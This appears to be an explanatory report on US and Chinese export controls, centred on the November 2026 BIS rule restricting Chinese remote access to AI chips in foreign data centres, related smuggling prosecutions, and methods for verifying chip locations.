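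Companies feared that the information would reach Chinese competitors, because the size, grade and quantity of magnets can reveal a lot about the motor they go into. The companies still usually provided the information, because some car factories were within weeks of running out of magnets.

In October 2025 China extended its export controls to goods made abroad. A company in Germany would have needed a Chinese licence to send a product to Japan if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the product's value. The ministry planned to generally refuse licences for military users, and to review case by case any use in making advanced chips or in AI research with military potential. These categories resemble those in American chip controls, and China's 50 per cent rule for subsidiaries of blacklisted companies resembled the one BIS had issued ten days earlier.

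The US government objected most strongly to this extension. President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the measures a "global supply-chain power grab". The Chinese Commerce Ministry replied that the United States had long done the same, and that the American control list had more than 3,000 items while China's had about 900.

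The EU had complained earlier, mostly about delay. The European Parliament called the April controls unjustified and coercive in a resolution that July. In October the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that China had properly dealt with only a little over half of some 2,000 priority applications from European companies. Requests for information added to these companies' delays, because each new request postponed the shipment.

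After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licences still apply to dysprosium, terbium and the five other metals, according to Global Rift.

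A separate 2024 measure imposed stricter checks on the end users of graphite sent to the United States and in principle banned exports there of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms makers use. People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China has suspended both restrictions until 27 January 2027. China's ban on exporting such goods to the American military still applies, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

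### How far the two regimes are comparable

China and the United States use similar legal methods. Each government requires its exporters to collect information from foreign buyers, refuses sales to military users, and claims authority over some goods made abroad. Each can withhold further shipments from a buyer that gives false answers. A European official who rejects China's request for customer names as an intrusion has to explain why the US request for a list of cloud users is different.

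Exports of chips and magnets can reasonably call for different questions. A chip can serve a new user every hour for years, so an exporter that wants to keep computing power from an army has to ask about users both before and after delivery. A magnet is built into a motor, and the motor into a car, so its end use is normally settled at the factory. Photographs of the production line may confirm that a loudspeaker maker makes loudspeakers, but it is harder to see why a licensing office needs the names of the maker's customers.

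China's controls also apply more broadly than the American ones. The January 2026 rule concerns buyers in China and Macau, and most American chip controls now depend on a connection with a small group of countries. China's April 2025 licences apply to buyers everywhere. Beijing can present this as equal treatment, but as a result, a dispute over American tariffs gave Chinese officials information about factories in Italy and India, whose governments had not imposed the tariffs.

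Beijing's best reply is that the United States also mixes security and trade motives. The January rule protects American customers' place in the queue for chips, and the chips incur a 25 per cent tariff on their way to China. Both governments have also suspended security rules as part of trade deals, which makes it harder for either to insist that those rules were essential.

Governments can find out more from buyers who have few alternatives. A carmaker without Chinese magnets may have to stop production, so China could demand detailed answers and usually get them. The United States wrote a more precise list of questions, but a Chinese company that dislikes them can buy Huawei chips, rent computing power abroad or, as in 2026, follow its government's advice and buy less.

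## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access

For Chinese companies that wanted to avoid US government scrutiny, renting chips in a third country was long the simplest alternative to buying them. The United States restricted this on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It is an "interim final rule", meaning that the agency put it into force at once and is taking comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual consultation on the 132-page text.

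The rule makes four main changes:

- Sellers need a licence for AI chips if they know that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere abroad, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents.
- Sellers need a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a foreign designer is not a controlled one.
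- The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had declined to enforce since May 2025, is formally repealed.

The first change applies to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or any arms-embargoed country. China is by far the most important of these countries here, so "Chinese customer" is shorthand for any customer in the group.

### The guidance of May 2026

The rule extends the November 2023 control, which covers sales of AI chips to Chinese-owned companies in third countries. In that control, BIS gave the example of a cloud or server company located outside China but headquartered there.

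The AI Diffusion Rule moved the 2023 control's requirement for the most powerful class of chips into its own worldwide licensing system, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce that system. Exporters had reason to wonder whether the 2023 control had lapsed. If it had, the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company could have bought H100s without a licence.

On 31 May 2026 BIS answered that the requirement still applied. It reasoned that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule covered only sales that did not involve Chinese-owned companies. Lawyers read the guidance the same way, and *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) advised exporters to keep applying for licences unless an exception was available.

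The guidance did not require "bona fide" data centre operators that otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using, storing or servicing chips they already had, "until further notice from BIS". This leniency was fair, since BIS had taken a year to clear up a doubt that its own announcement had created. But operators could not rely on it for long-term plans, because BIS could end it with a notice.

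The guidance also did not restrict renting. In the summer of 2026, a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy a thousand H100s, but a Malaysian company could generally buy the same chips and rent them to the subsidiary.

### What section 744.24 requires

The November rule deals with such rentals in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster explain that the section also covers servers built around the chips, as well as related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory.

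The rule covers data centres in any foreign country, "wherever located", so it applies equally in Frankfurt and Johor. Johnson incorrectly describes it as a restriction on data centres in arms-embargoed countries. European officials who objected to the tiers of January 2025 have less reason to object to this rule.

"Knowledge" has the same wide meaning as elsewhere in the EAR. The rule also covers "direct or indirect" access, which includes access by Chinese companies that rent through a reseller.

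The Bureau of Industry and Security also states that data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", covering any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China or the other listed countries. This goes further than the licence requirement needs. A Singapore company with a 15 per cent Chinese shareholder may have its headquarters and ultimate parent in Singapore, but an operator still has to find out about the shareholder, if only to confirm that the stake doesn't amount to control.

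Unlike the 2024 proposal for cloud companies, the new rule depends mainly on where the parent company is headquartered, and it also applies to a Malaysian company that buys its own chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review licence applications for remote access case by case. Under its policy of January 2026, applications from Chinese-owned companies to buy chips for their own data centres abroad still face a presumption of denial. These companies thus have a better chance of permission to rent chips abroad than to buy them. One justification is that the owner of the chips can cut off a tenant that breaks the conditions, but this works only if the owner notices the breach and is willing to lose the rent.

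### How much computing power the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to just under 758 H100s. A data centre can therefore provide Chinese customers with up to 757 H100s without a licence requirement under this section.

Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are newer. Nvidia's GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. At 8 bits it performs about 5,000 trillion, for a TPP of 40,000, but the EAR use the higher figure.

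| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 201 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips. Two racks stay below the threshold, and a third exceeds it.

An installation of 201 GB300s is small by industry standards, needing about 0.6 megawatts by Just Security's ratio for the Gulf. Sellers now have a reason to ask about Chinese tenants at sites that use far less than the 10 megawatts at which BIS recommended closer scrutiny in May 2025.

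The threshold is also low compared with the computing power developers use to train the largest models. A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, roughly a fortieth of the 10²⁶ at which Biden's AI order would have required a report. The Singapore tenant with 2,000 H100s would be renting 31.7 million TPP, more than two and a half times the new threshold.

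A low threshold is defensible because BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and a company can run a useful model on a few hundred chips. But a low threshold also means the rule affects many ordinary businesses. For example, if a Chinese car maker rented three racks of GB300s in Germany to develop driver-assistance software, the rule would apply to its cloud provider.

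TPP measures speed, so a threshold in TPP does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. Renting 800 H100s for a weekend appears to exceed the threshold and renting 700 for five years appears not to, although the customer with 700 could do several hundred times as much computing.

### Linked data centres, later changes and foreign-made servers

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", because an operator could otherwise easily stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The link can be purely digital, so a site in Malaysia and a site in Japan may count as one.

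Large cloud companies routinely connect their sites in this way. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separation would make an inspector's work easier, but it could also let an operator keep each site under the threshold while exceeding it in total. Ten unconnected sites with 750 H100s each would hold 7,500 chips, and no site would exceed 12,000,000 TPP. Training one model across the sites would be difficult without a shared network, but each site could run its own copy of a finished model to answer users' questions.

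It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them combined. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes of access for "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent, whereas Morrison Foerster refer to "companies". If BIS counts each customer separately, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese companies. If it adds them together, the second customer would take the data centre over the threshold. A cautious operator will add them together until BIS clarifies the rule. Morrison Foerster name the threshold and the method of aggregation as key subjects for industry comments.

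The section continues to apply after delivery. If a data centre starts providing more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers years after it received the chips, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the "transfer" must obtain a licence, even if they bought the chips second-hand and took no part in the original export. Since the test depends on the tenant's ultimate parent, an acquisition can also turn an existing tenant into a Chinese customer. If a Chinese group buys a Thai company that rents 900 H100s, the operator then has a Chinese customer above the threshold, even if the Thai company's use of the chips does not change.

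BIS also closed a possible gap for foreign-made servers. If a manufacturer abroad builds a system in which US-origin chips make up 20 per cent of the value, the EAR's 25 per cent limit would ordinarily leave that system outside the rules for most destinations. But under section 744.24, a re-exporter can't rely on that limit if it knows the system will go to a data centre of the prohibited kind.

### The exception for recommendation systems

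The rule does not require a licence for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops use to choose which products to show a customer and that social media companies use to choose posts and videos. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as others.

This is a large exception, because recommendations are a main business of some of the Chinese companies that rent the most compute, such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok. There is a good case for the exception, because without it the rule might have disrupted shopping and video services in countries that have no part in the dispute.

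The exception will be hard to police, because the same H100s that rank videos in the evening can train a language model overnight. Usage patterns may differ, since recommendation work for the public tends to rise and fall with the number of people online, while a training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks. An operator could treat steady use as a warning sign, but training a recommendation model can produce it too. A tenant with both kinds of work also has no incentive to separate them, so the exception will often depend on the tenant's own description of its work.

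### Existing services and the dispute over past ones

Some data centres were already providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must have obtained a licence, not just applied for one, by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November. Goods already on their way to a buyer have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

A data centre that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This wording is odd, because ignoring a licence requirement usually leads to a penalty for the violation. The reason may be that BIS regulates exports, re-exports and transfers, and nothing new happens to the chips when an existing service continues. BIS would have to argue that continued renting is one of those three activities. It has much clearer authority to stop the next delivery to the data centre.

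The threat's effect therefore depends on the operator's plans. A growing cloud company that needs the latest Nvidia chips every year will take it seriously, but an operator that has filled its building with H100s under a five-year contract with one Chinese tenant may decide it can manage without new deliveries.

The rule also contains statements about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions". Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* argues, based on the old advisory opinions, that US export controls did not bar such remote access before the rule.

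The 2023 control covers chips destined "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent, and its reach may depend heavily on the word "for". Suppose a Malaysian company ordered 5,000 H100s only after a Chinese company had agreed to rent all of them for their whole working life. An official could argue that the chips were in effect for the Chinese company. The Malaysian company could answer that it owned the chips, kept them in its own building and sold a service, and that BIS had held since 2009 that selling such a service was not an export. The official's reading seems plausible in this extreme case, but it is much weaker for a cloud company that bought chips for general use and later rented some to a Chinese customer.

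If the original delivery broke the law, General Prohibition Ten could also make it risky for others to finance or service the chips today. An operator applying for a licence before February would have to describe its existing Chinese business to the agency that might investigate it. Some operators may prefer to end the contracts quietly, and BIS would then learn less about past rentals than might be expected from the deadline.

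### Repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule and licences for five countries

The rule formally removes the worldwide licence requirement of January 2025 and most of what came with it, including several exceptions and the controls on the weights of advanced models. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, through which US law covers chips made in Taiwan. Destination-based licence requirements again apply to the country groups they covered before 2025, including countries that the United States considers a risk for national security or missile technology. A purely Polish buyer's location no longer triggers a licence requirement, which settles the main grievance of the 17 EU members that were in the middle tier.

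Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil lost the same freedom. BIS says it selected them because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". In these countries, sales to local and other non-American companies require a licence whether or not those companies have Chinese tenants, and there is no equivalent of the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

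The licence requirement for the five countries doesn't apply if the chips are going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". Morrison Foerster says the exclusion can depend on either the ultimate consignee, meaning the final recipient of the goods, or the end user. The company that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must do the reporting. For example, an American cloud company in Johor can receive chips without a licence, but its supplier has to report to BIS.

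To use the exclusion, the supplier must establish where the recipient or its parent has its headquarters. This is easy when the recipient is Microsoft and harder when it is a new company with an office in Delaware and investors in several countries. A report of the recipient, the site and the number of chips would help BIS trace hardware, but BIS would learn little about end clients unless the report also covered the American company's tenants.

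The exclusion applies only to the licence requirement for the five countries. If an American cloud company in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese customer, section 744.24 applies just as it would to a local competitor. But the competitor has to apply for a licence for every delivery of new chips, while the American company's supplier files a report. American ownership may make it easier for US investigators to obtain records, but it doesn't make what a tenant says about itself more accurate.

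BIS is also putting pressure on governments. It will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the US export control system, and blacklisting or temporary export bans for the foreign persons involved. In 2024 and early 2025, BIS sought assurances from host governments in exchange for easier access to chips. Now a government that does not investigate its own data centres risks losing that access, and perhaps some of its trade with the United States, even if it has signed no agreement.

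The rule also changes the requirements for chip factories, an earlier stage of the supply chain. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips designed for data centres unless the factory or the company that packages them can show otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to rebut this presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent is. A foundry in Taiwan therefore has to know who owns the design company that places the order, just as a data centre has to know who owns its tenant. The change is meant to stop a Chinese company from having its own AI chips made through a design firm in a third country.

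### An operator with Chinese tenants

Selat Cloud is an invented company headquartered in Kuala Lumpur. It has 2,400 H100s in Johor and 1,200 in Osaka, all delivered before November 2026. The two sites share work and keep copies of each other's data, so they are linked. Selat has five large tenants.

| Tenant | H100s rented | What Selat has to find out | TPP that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian bank | 800 in Johor | Whether its ultimate parent is still Malaysian | None |
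| Singapore software company with a parent in Shenzhen | 450 in Johor | The parent behind its holding companies | 7.1 million |
| Games company in Hangzhou | 250 in Osaka | Little, because its headquarters is plain from its registration | 4.0 million |
| Chinese online shop | 600 in Johor | Whether the chips run only product recommendations | None if so, otherwise up to 9.5 million |
| South Korean reseller | 400 in Osaka | Who its customers are and who owns them | Up to 6.3 million |

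If Selat adds its Chinese customers together, the software and games companies account for 700 chips and 11.1 million TPP. The total would exceed the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP if the reseller provided as few as 58 of its 400 chips to Chinese companies, or if the online shop used 58 of its chips to train a chatbot. Selat therefore needs reliable information about both of these tenants.

Selat might avoid the problem by disconnecting the two sites. Johor would then have 7.1 million TPP of Chinese business and Osaka 4.0 million, which would leave much more room at each. But Selat could no longer move work between them when one is full or breaks down.

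The EAR generally require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years. Selat would want a dated ownership chart for each tenant, a count of the chips each tenant used over time, and evidence for the online shop's claim about recommendations. It also needs a description of the network between its sites, which determines whether the sites are counted together or separately. From the reseller, it needs the names and owners of its customers, or at least a contractual limit on Chinese business that Selat can check. Selat needs to repeat its questions during the contract because a tenant's ownership can change.

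**What to tell the supplier.** Suppose Selat orders 300 more H100s for a Japanese university to use in Osaka. Under section 744.24, whether the seller needs a licence depends on the data centre as a whole, not just on the university's identity. Read literally, the section requires a licence even for chips that no Chinese company will ever use if the linked sites already provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers. Selat therefore has to tell the seller how much computing power it provides to Chinese customers across all its linked sites, and how it knows. The seller could accept a total with supporting evidence, but a cautious seller will ask for the customers' names.

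An order for Johor is simpler but slower. Because Selat has no American parent, its supplier needs a licence to ship there even if Selat gives up every Chinese customer.

If Selat stays below the threshold and buys only for Osaka, BIS may receive no information about its tenants. Their names stay with Selat and perhaps its supplier. BIS learns more if one of them applies for a licence or if BIS opens an investigation. If Selat's total was already over the threshold before publication, it has until 17 February to obtain a licence. If its total first exceeds the threshold later, it needs the licence before it provides the extra computing power.

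This example helps explain why, as CNBC reported, sellers of Nvidia chips now refuse to supply newer cloud companies that will rent any of the capacity to Chinese firms. The law would let Selat serve some Chinese customers. But a seller can't easily verify the reseller's list or the online shop's workload, and could be liable for an unlicensed export if it makes a mistake. The seller loses little by refusing all such business while other buyers are waiting for scarce chips.

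### Why BIS regulates the chips and not the rental

BIS chose to regulate the supply and use of chips in data centres that rent out computing power, rather than trying to declare that the rental itself is an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule "materially narrows" the old position that such a service is not an export, but does not "entirely upend" it.

This choice was legally safer than controlling the service directly. BIS undoubtedly has authority over the shipment of an H100, and a control based on what a buyer will do with an item is a familiar part of the EAR. A direct control would have contradicted two published opinions, and Congress had not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would provide clear authority to impose one.

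It also gives BIS leverage over foreign operators. A Malaysian cloud company with no American staff or bank accounts might ignore a US rule on its services, but it still needs its chip supplier. The control therefore works best against companies that expect to keep buying American chips, and it weakens as Chinese chips improve.

The rule's largest gap is in the United States. Delivering a chip to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, so the rule lets ByteDance rent any number of GB300s there, while 201 of them in Osaka could require a licence. American officials can investigate a data centre in Virginia much more easily than one in Osaka, which is some reason to treat them differently. But the 2024 proposal to make American cloud companies identify customers such as ByteDance has not been finalised.

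### Responses in Washington and among lawyers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down days before BIS released the rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Huang, which included questions about Nvidia's sales to the cloud company Megaspeed.

In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule and praised the government for "closing dangerous export control loopholes". The rule does close them for data centres abroad above the threshold, but his statement that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale" to China goes further than the rule, under which BIS will consider licences case by case.

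*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for artificial intelligence.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan for *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

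BIS staff will have to decide when two data centres are linked, what proof of a recommendation system is enough, and whether to add a data centre's Chinese customers together. If they did not draft those terms, they may need to consult the departments that did before answering operators' questions, and existing services have only until 17 February to obtain their licences.

Morrison Foerster advises data centres, cloud companies and chipmakers to review their customer checks and contracts promptly, and to consider raising their concerns with BIS directly or through trade associations. Companies that raise concerns must decide how much to reveal, because BIS publishes comments unless the sender marks them as confidential business information. For example, a cloud company that explains why 12,000,000 TPP is too low may have to describe the Chinese customers it hopes to keep.

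## Checking what was declared: the server diversion prosecutions and US inspections

Even under the November rule, BIS depends heavily on what data centres and their customers declare. Criminal cases from 2025 and 2026 are the best public evidence of what happens when a declaration is false. The four main cases all concern smuggled hardware, not undisclosed tenants.

### The alleged front company in Southeast Asia

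In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro, a California server maker, with conspiring to divert its servers to China. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) lists them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker. The prosecutors did not charge the company.

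The declared buyer was a Southeast Asian company, unnamed in the indictment, that prosecutors say was a front for customers in China. It bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to Converge Digest, and about $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The larger figure is the value of the purchases, though the press often reports it as the amount diverted.

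The manufacturer, Supermicro, and the US government each tried to confirm that the servers were where the buyer said. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report that the conspirators allegedly showed Supermicro's compliance teams thousands of non-working replicas after shipping the real machines to China. In December 2025, Sun allegedly helped stage replicas and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to see servers that were supposedly in storage, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). It is not public whether the officer believed Sun. The charges came three months later, so investigators may already have been suspicious.

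Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial was due in November, but the court moved it to March 2027 after the defence disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven despite Sun's plea.

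Supermicro has ended its relationship with all three. Its independent directors hired a law firm and forensic accountants to investigate, according to Fortune (2026). In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors also indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents to cover up exports of AI servers to China. They reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026). If the prosecutors are right, some of the false paperwork came from employees of companies that were supposed to check it.

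### Three smaller cases

Morrison Foerster describes three earlier prosecutions. The amounts in the table are not directly comparable because prosecutors valued the goods in some cases and counted payments in others.

| Case | Amount | What the defendants allegedly declared | What happened to the checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro-linked servers, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of purchases, with $510 million diverted in a few weeks | A buyer in Southeast Asia | Manufacturer's and US inspectors allegedly saw replicas | One guilty plea, one trial due in March 2027, one defendant a fugitive when charged |
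| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | At least $160 million of chips, including attempted exports | Customers in the United States, Taiwan and Thailand | Goods travelled under false brands and descriptions | One guilty plea and two others charged, as of early 2026 |
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | Nearly $4 million in transfers from China | End users in Malaysia and Thailand | Orders went through although the buyer had no real role in the chip industry | Four people charged, as of early 2026 |
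| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | About $1 million from one Chinese company, and other payments | Freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | The company failed a BIS check in Singapore | Two people charged, as of early 2026 |

In Gatekeeper, some of the chips were supposedly for American customers. A sale within the United States needs no export licence, so BIS had no foreign address to inspect and no end user to approve. The sellers' own checks on their buyers were the only protection at that stage.

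Some of the warning signs were plain. ALX's founders set up the company 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips ALX sold, and Janford Realtor was nominally a property company. Another warning sign was that the Gatekeeper defendant who pleaded guilty had received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, although the declared customers were elsewhere. The smugglers' banks could see such transfers, but a server maker would normally see only a payment from an American company.

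ALX is the only one of the four cases in which a US inspection is publicly known to have gone badly for the exporter. But prosecutors say its shipments ran from October 2022 to July 2025, so the inspection did not quickly end the business.

These are criminal cases, so the Justice Department needs evidence of wilful or knowing misconduct. A distributor that merely failed to ask about a suspicious customer is more likely to face a civil penalty from BIS. Convictions also don't recover the servers from China.

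### How an end-use check works

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check: a visit to the proposed customer before deciding on a licence, and a post-shipment verification after the goods arrive. Its analysts choose which transactions to check, for example because the product is sensitive, the customer is unknown or someone has sent in a tip. An export control officer stationed at an American embassy usually carries out the check, though BIS also sends agents from the United States.

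A state may not exercise police powers on another's territory without permission, so a visit requires the host government's consent as well as the company's. The host government may ask for notice or send an official along. A request for notice is reasonable, but it gives a dishonest company time to prepare.

Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of putting the company on its Unverified List. Sellers to a listed company face extra paperwork and cannot use licence exceptions. After another 60 days, BIS can move to put the company on the Entity List. An honest data centre could therefore lose its chip supply because its government would not let an inspector in.

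Once inside, the inspectors can compare serial numbers with the export papers, check whether the building has enough power and cooling, and question the staff. Replicas like those in the Supermicro-linked case could pass a check of labels, so a better test is to pick servers at random and ask someone to switch them on.

Random choice matters more than the number of machines tested. Suppose one server in ten is a fake, and the inspector tests 30 chosen at random:

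Chance of finding at least one fake = 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

The calculation is worthless if the company chooses the 30. It also assumes that the servers can run. The machines that the Commerce officer came to see in December 2025 were supposedly in storage, where servers have no power or network connection and nobody expects them to be working. An inspector could still have one unpacked and connected, but that takes time, equipment and a cooperative host.

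Suppose inspectors visit Selat Cloud, the invented operator, whose 2,400 chips in Johor fill 300 servers. At a minute per server, an inspector could read every serial number in five hours and find that they all match the invoices. That check would not reveal that the software company with a parent in Shenzhen is renting 450 of the chips.

The inspectors would need contracts, payment records, ownership charts and log-in records to learn about tenants. A company that agreed to show its machines has not necessarily agreed to show these records, and it could reasonably refuse in order to protect its customers' confidentiality.

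### Too few inspectors

As of 2025, BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one covering all of Southeast Asia and Australia. In recent years, BIS has typically made somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year. These cover exports of every kind, from aircraft parts to laboratory chemicals, so only a fraction can have involved AI chips.

Congress increased BIS's budget by 23 per cent for the 2026 fiscal year, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster. That could pay for a useful number of additional officers. But the November rule gave BIS much more to check, particularly in Southeast Asia, which has four of the five countries the rule singles out.

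Nvidia also visits customers itself after shipment. It has better technical knowledge than an embassy official and can refuse to supply a customer that turns its staff away, but it has a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong at a large buyer's site. Supermicro's experience suggests that a manufacturer's visits can fail even when its compliance staff do their best, particularly if some of their colleagues are part of the scheme.

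### How many chips were diverted

Nobody has a reliable count, and the available figures measure different things.

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they worked largely from press reports and other indirect evidence and had to judge how much smuggling had escaped notice.

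The *Financial Times* gave a narrower estimate in July 2025, reporting that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade, and some of the sellers may have exaggerated.

The prosecutors' figures come from particular companies' records, so they are probably the most precise, but they cover only schemes that investigators found. They also allow a rough chip count. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000 to $500,000, $510 million buys about 1,000 to 1,700 servers, or 8,000 to 14,000 chips. The full $2.5 billion buys 5,000 to 8,300 servers, or 40,000 to 67,000 chips, which fits the allegation that the conspirators needed thousands of replicas.

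If most of those servers did reach China, one alleged front company accounted for tens of thousands of chips over two years. That makes the low end of Grunewald and Fist's range look too low, even though many of the purchases came after the year they studied. The newspaper's $1 billion should not be added to the prosecutors' total, because their periods overlap and both figures may include some of the same servers.

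The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling its AI chips to China. Martin reports that Huang resigned in November 2026 and that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled to China (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The disagreement is now mostly about the scale of the smuggling and how to respond to it.

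### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Inspectors could avoid many visits if they could verify a chip's location remotely. The usual proposal for doing this is the timing test that BIS suggested in January 2025.

The test works well for ruling out long distances. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a trusted server in Singapore. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

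The method is much less useful over short distances. Fist, a former engineer, told reporters that it would identify the country a chip was in, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Much of the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is closer than that to Singapore, so a server could cross the border without failing the test.

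The trusted server also has to verify which chip is answering. Otherwise a smuggler could have a computer in Singapore reply for a chip in China. The chip signs its answer with a secret key built into the hardware, a process called attestation. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could still make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. They might try to do this by extracting the key, which is far harder than copying a label.

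A signed, timely answer is strong evidence that a particular chip was within a certain distance of the server at that moment. A missing answer is much harder to interpret, because the chip may be in China, broken, disconnected or still in its box. The servers supposedly in storage in December 2025 would not have answered whether or not they were really there. Regulators could require every chip to answer within, say, 60 days of delivery and treat a missing answer as grounds for a visit.

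Like a count of machines, a timing test cannot identify remote users.

### Nvidia's software

Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA is making compulsory for foreign neoclouds, began in 2025 as an optional service for customers to monitor their chips. It uses server telemetry and communication delays to assess where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the records support BIS audits.

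The software now covers more than 100,000 chips, compared with the 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong in early November. Attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the later Vera Rubin generation. The indictment in the Supermicro-linked case names the B200, a Blackwell chip, but also the older H100 and H200. Those older chips are still powerful enough to need a licence for China, and many are already abroad.

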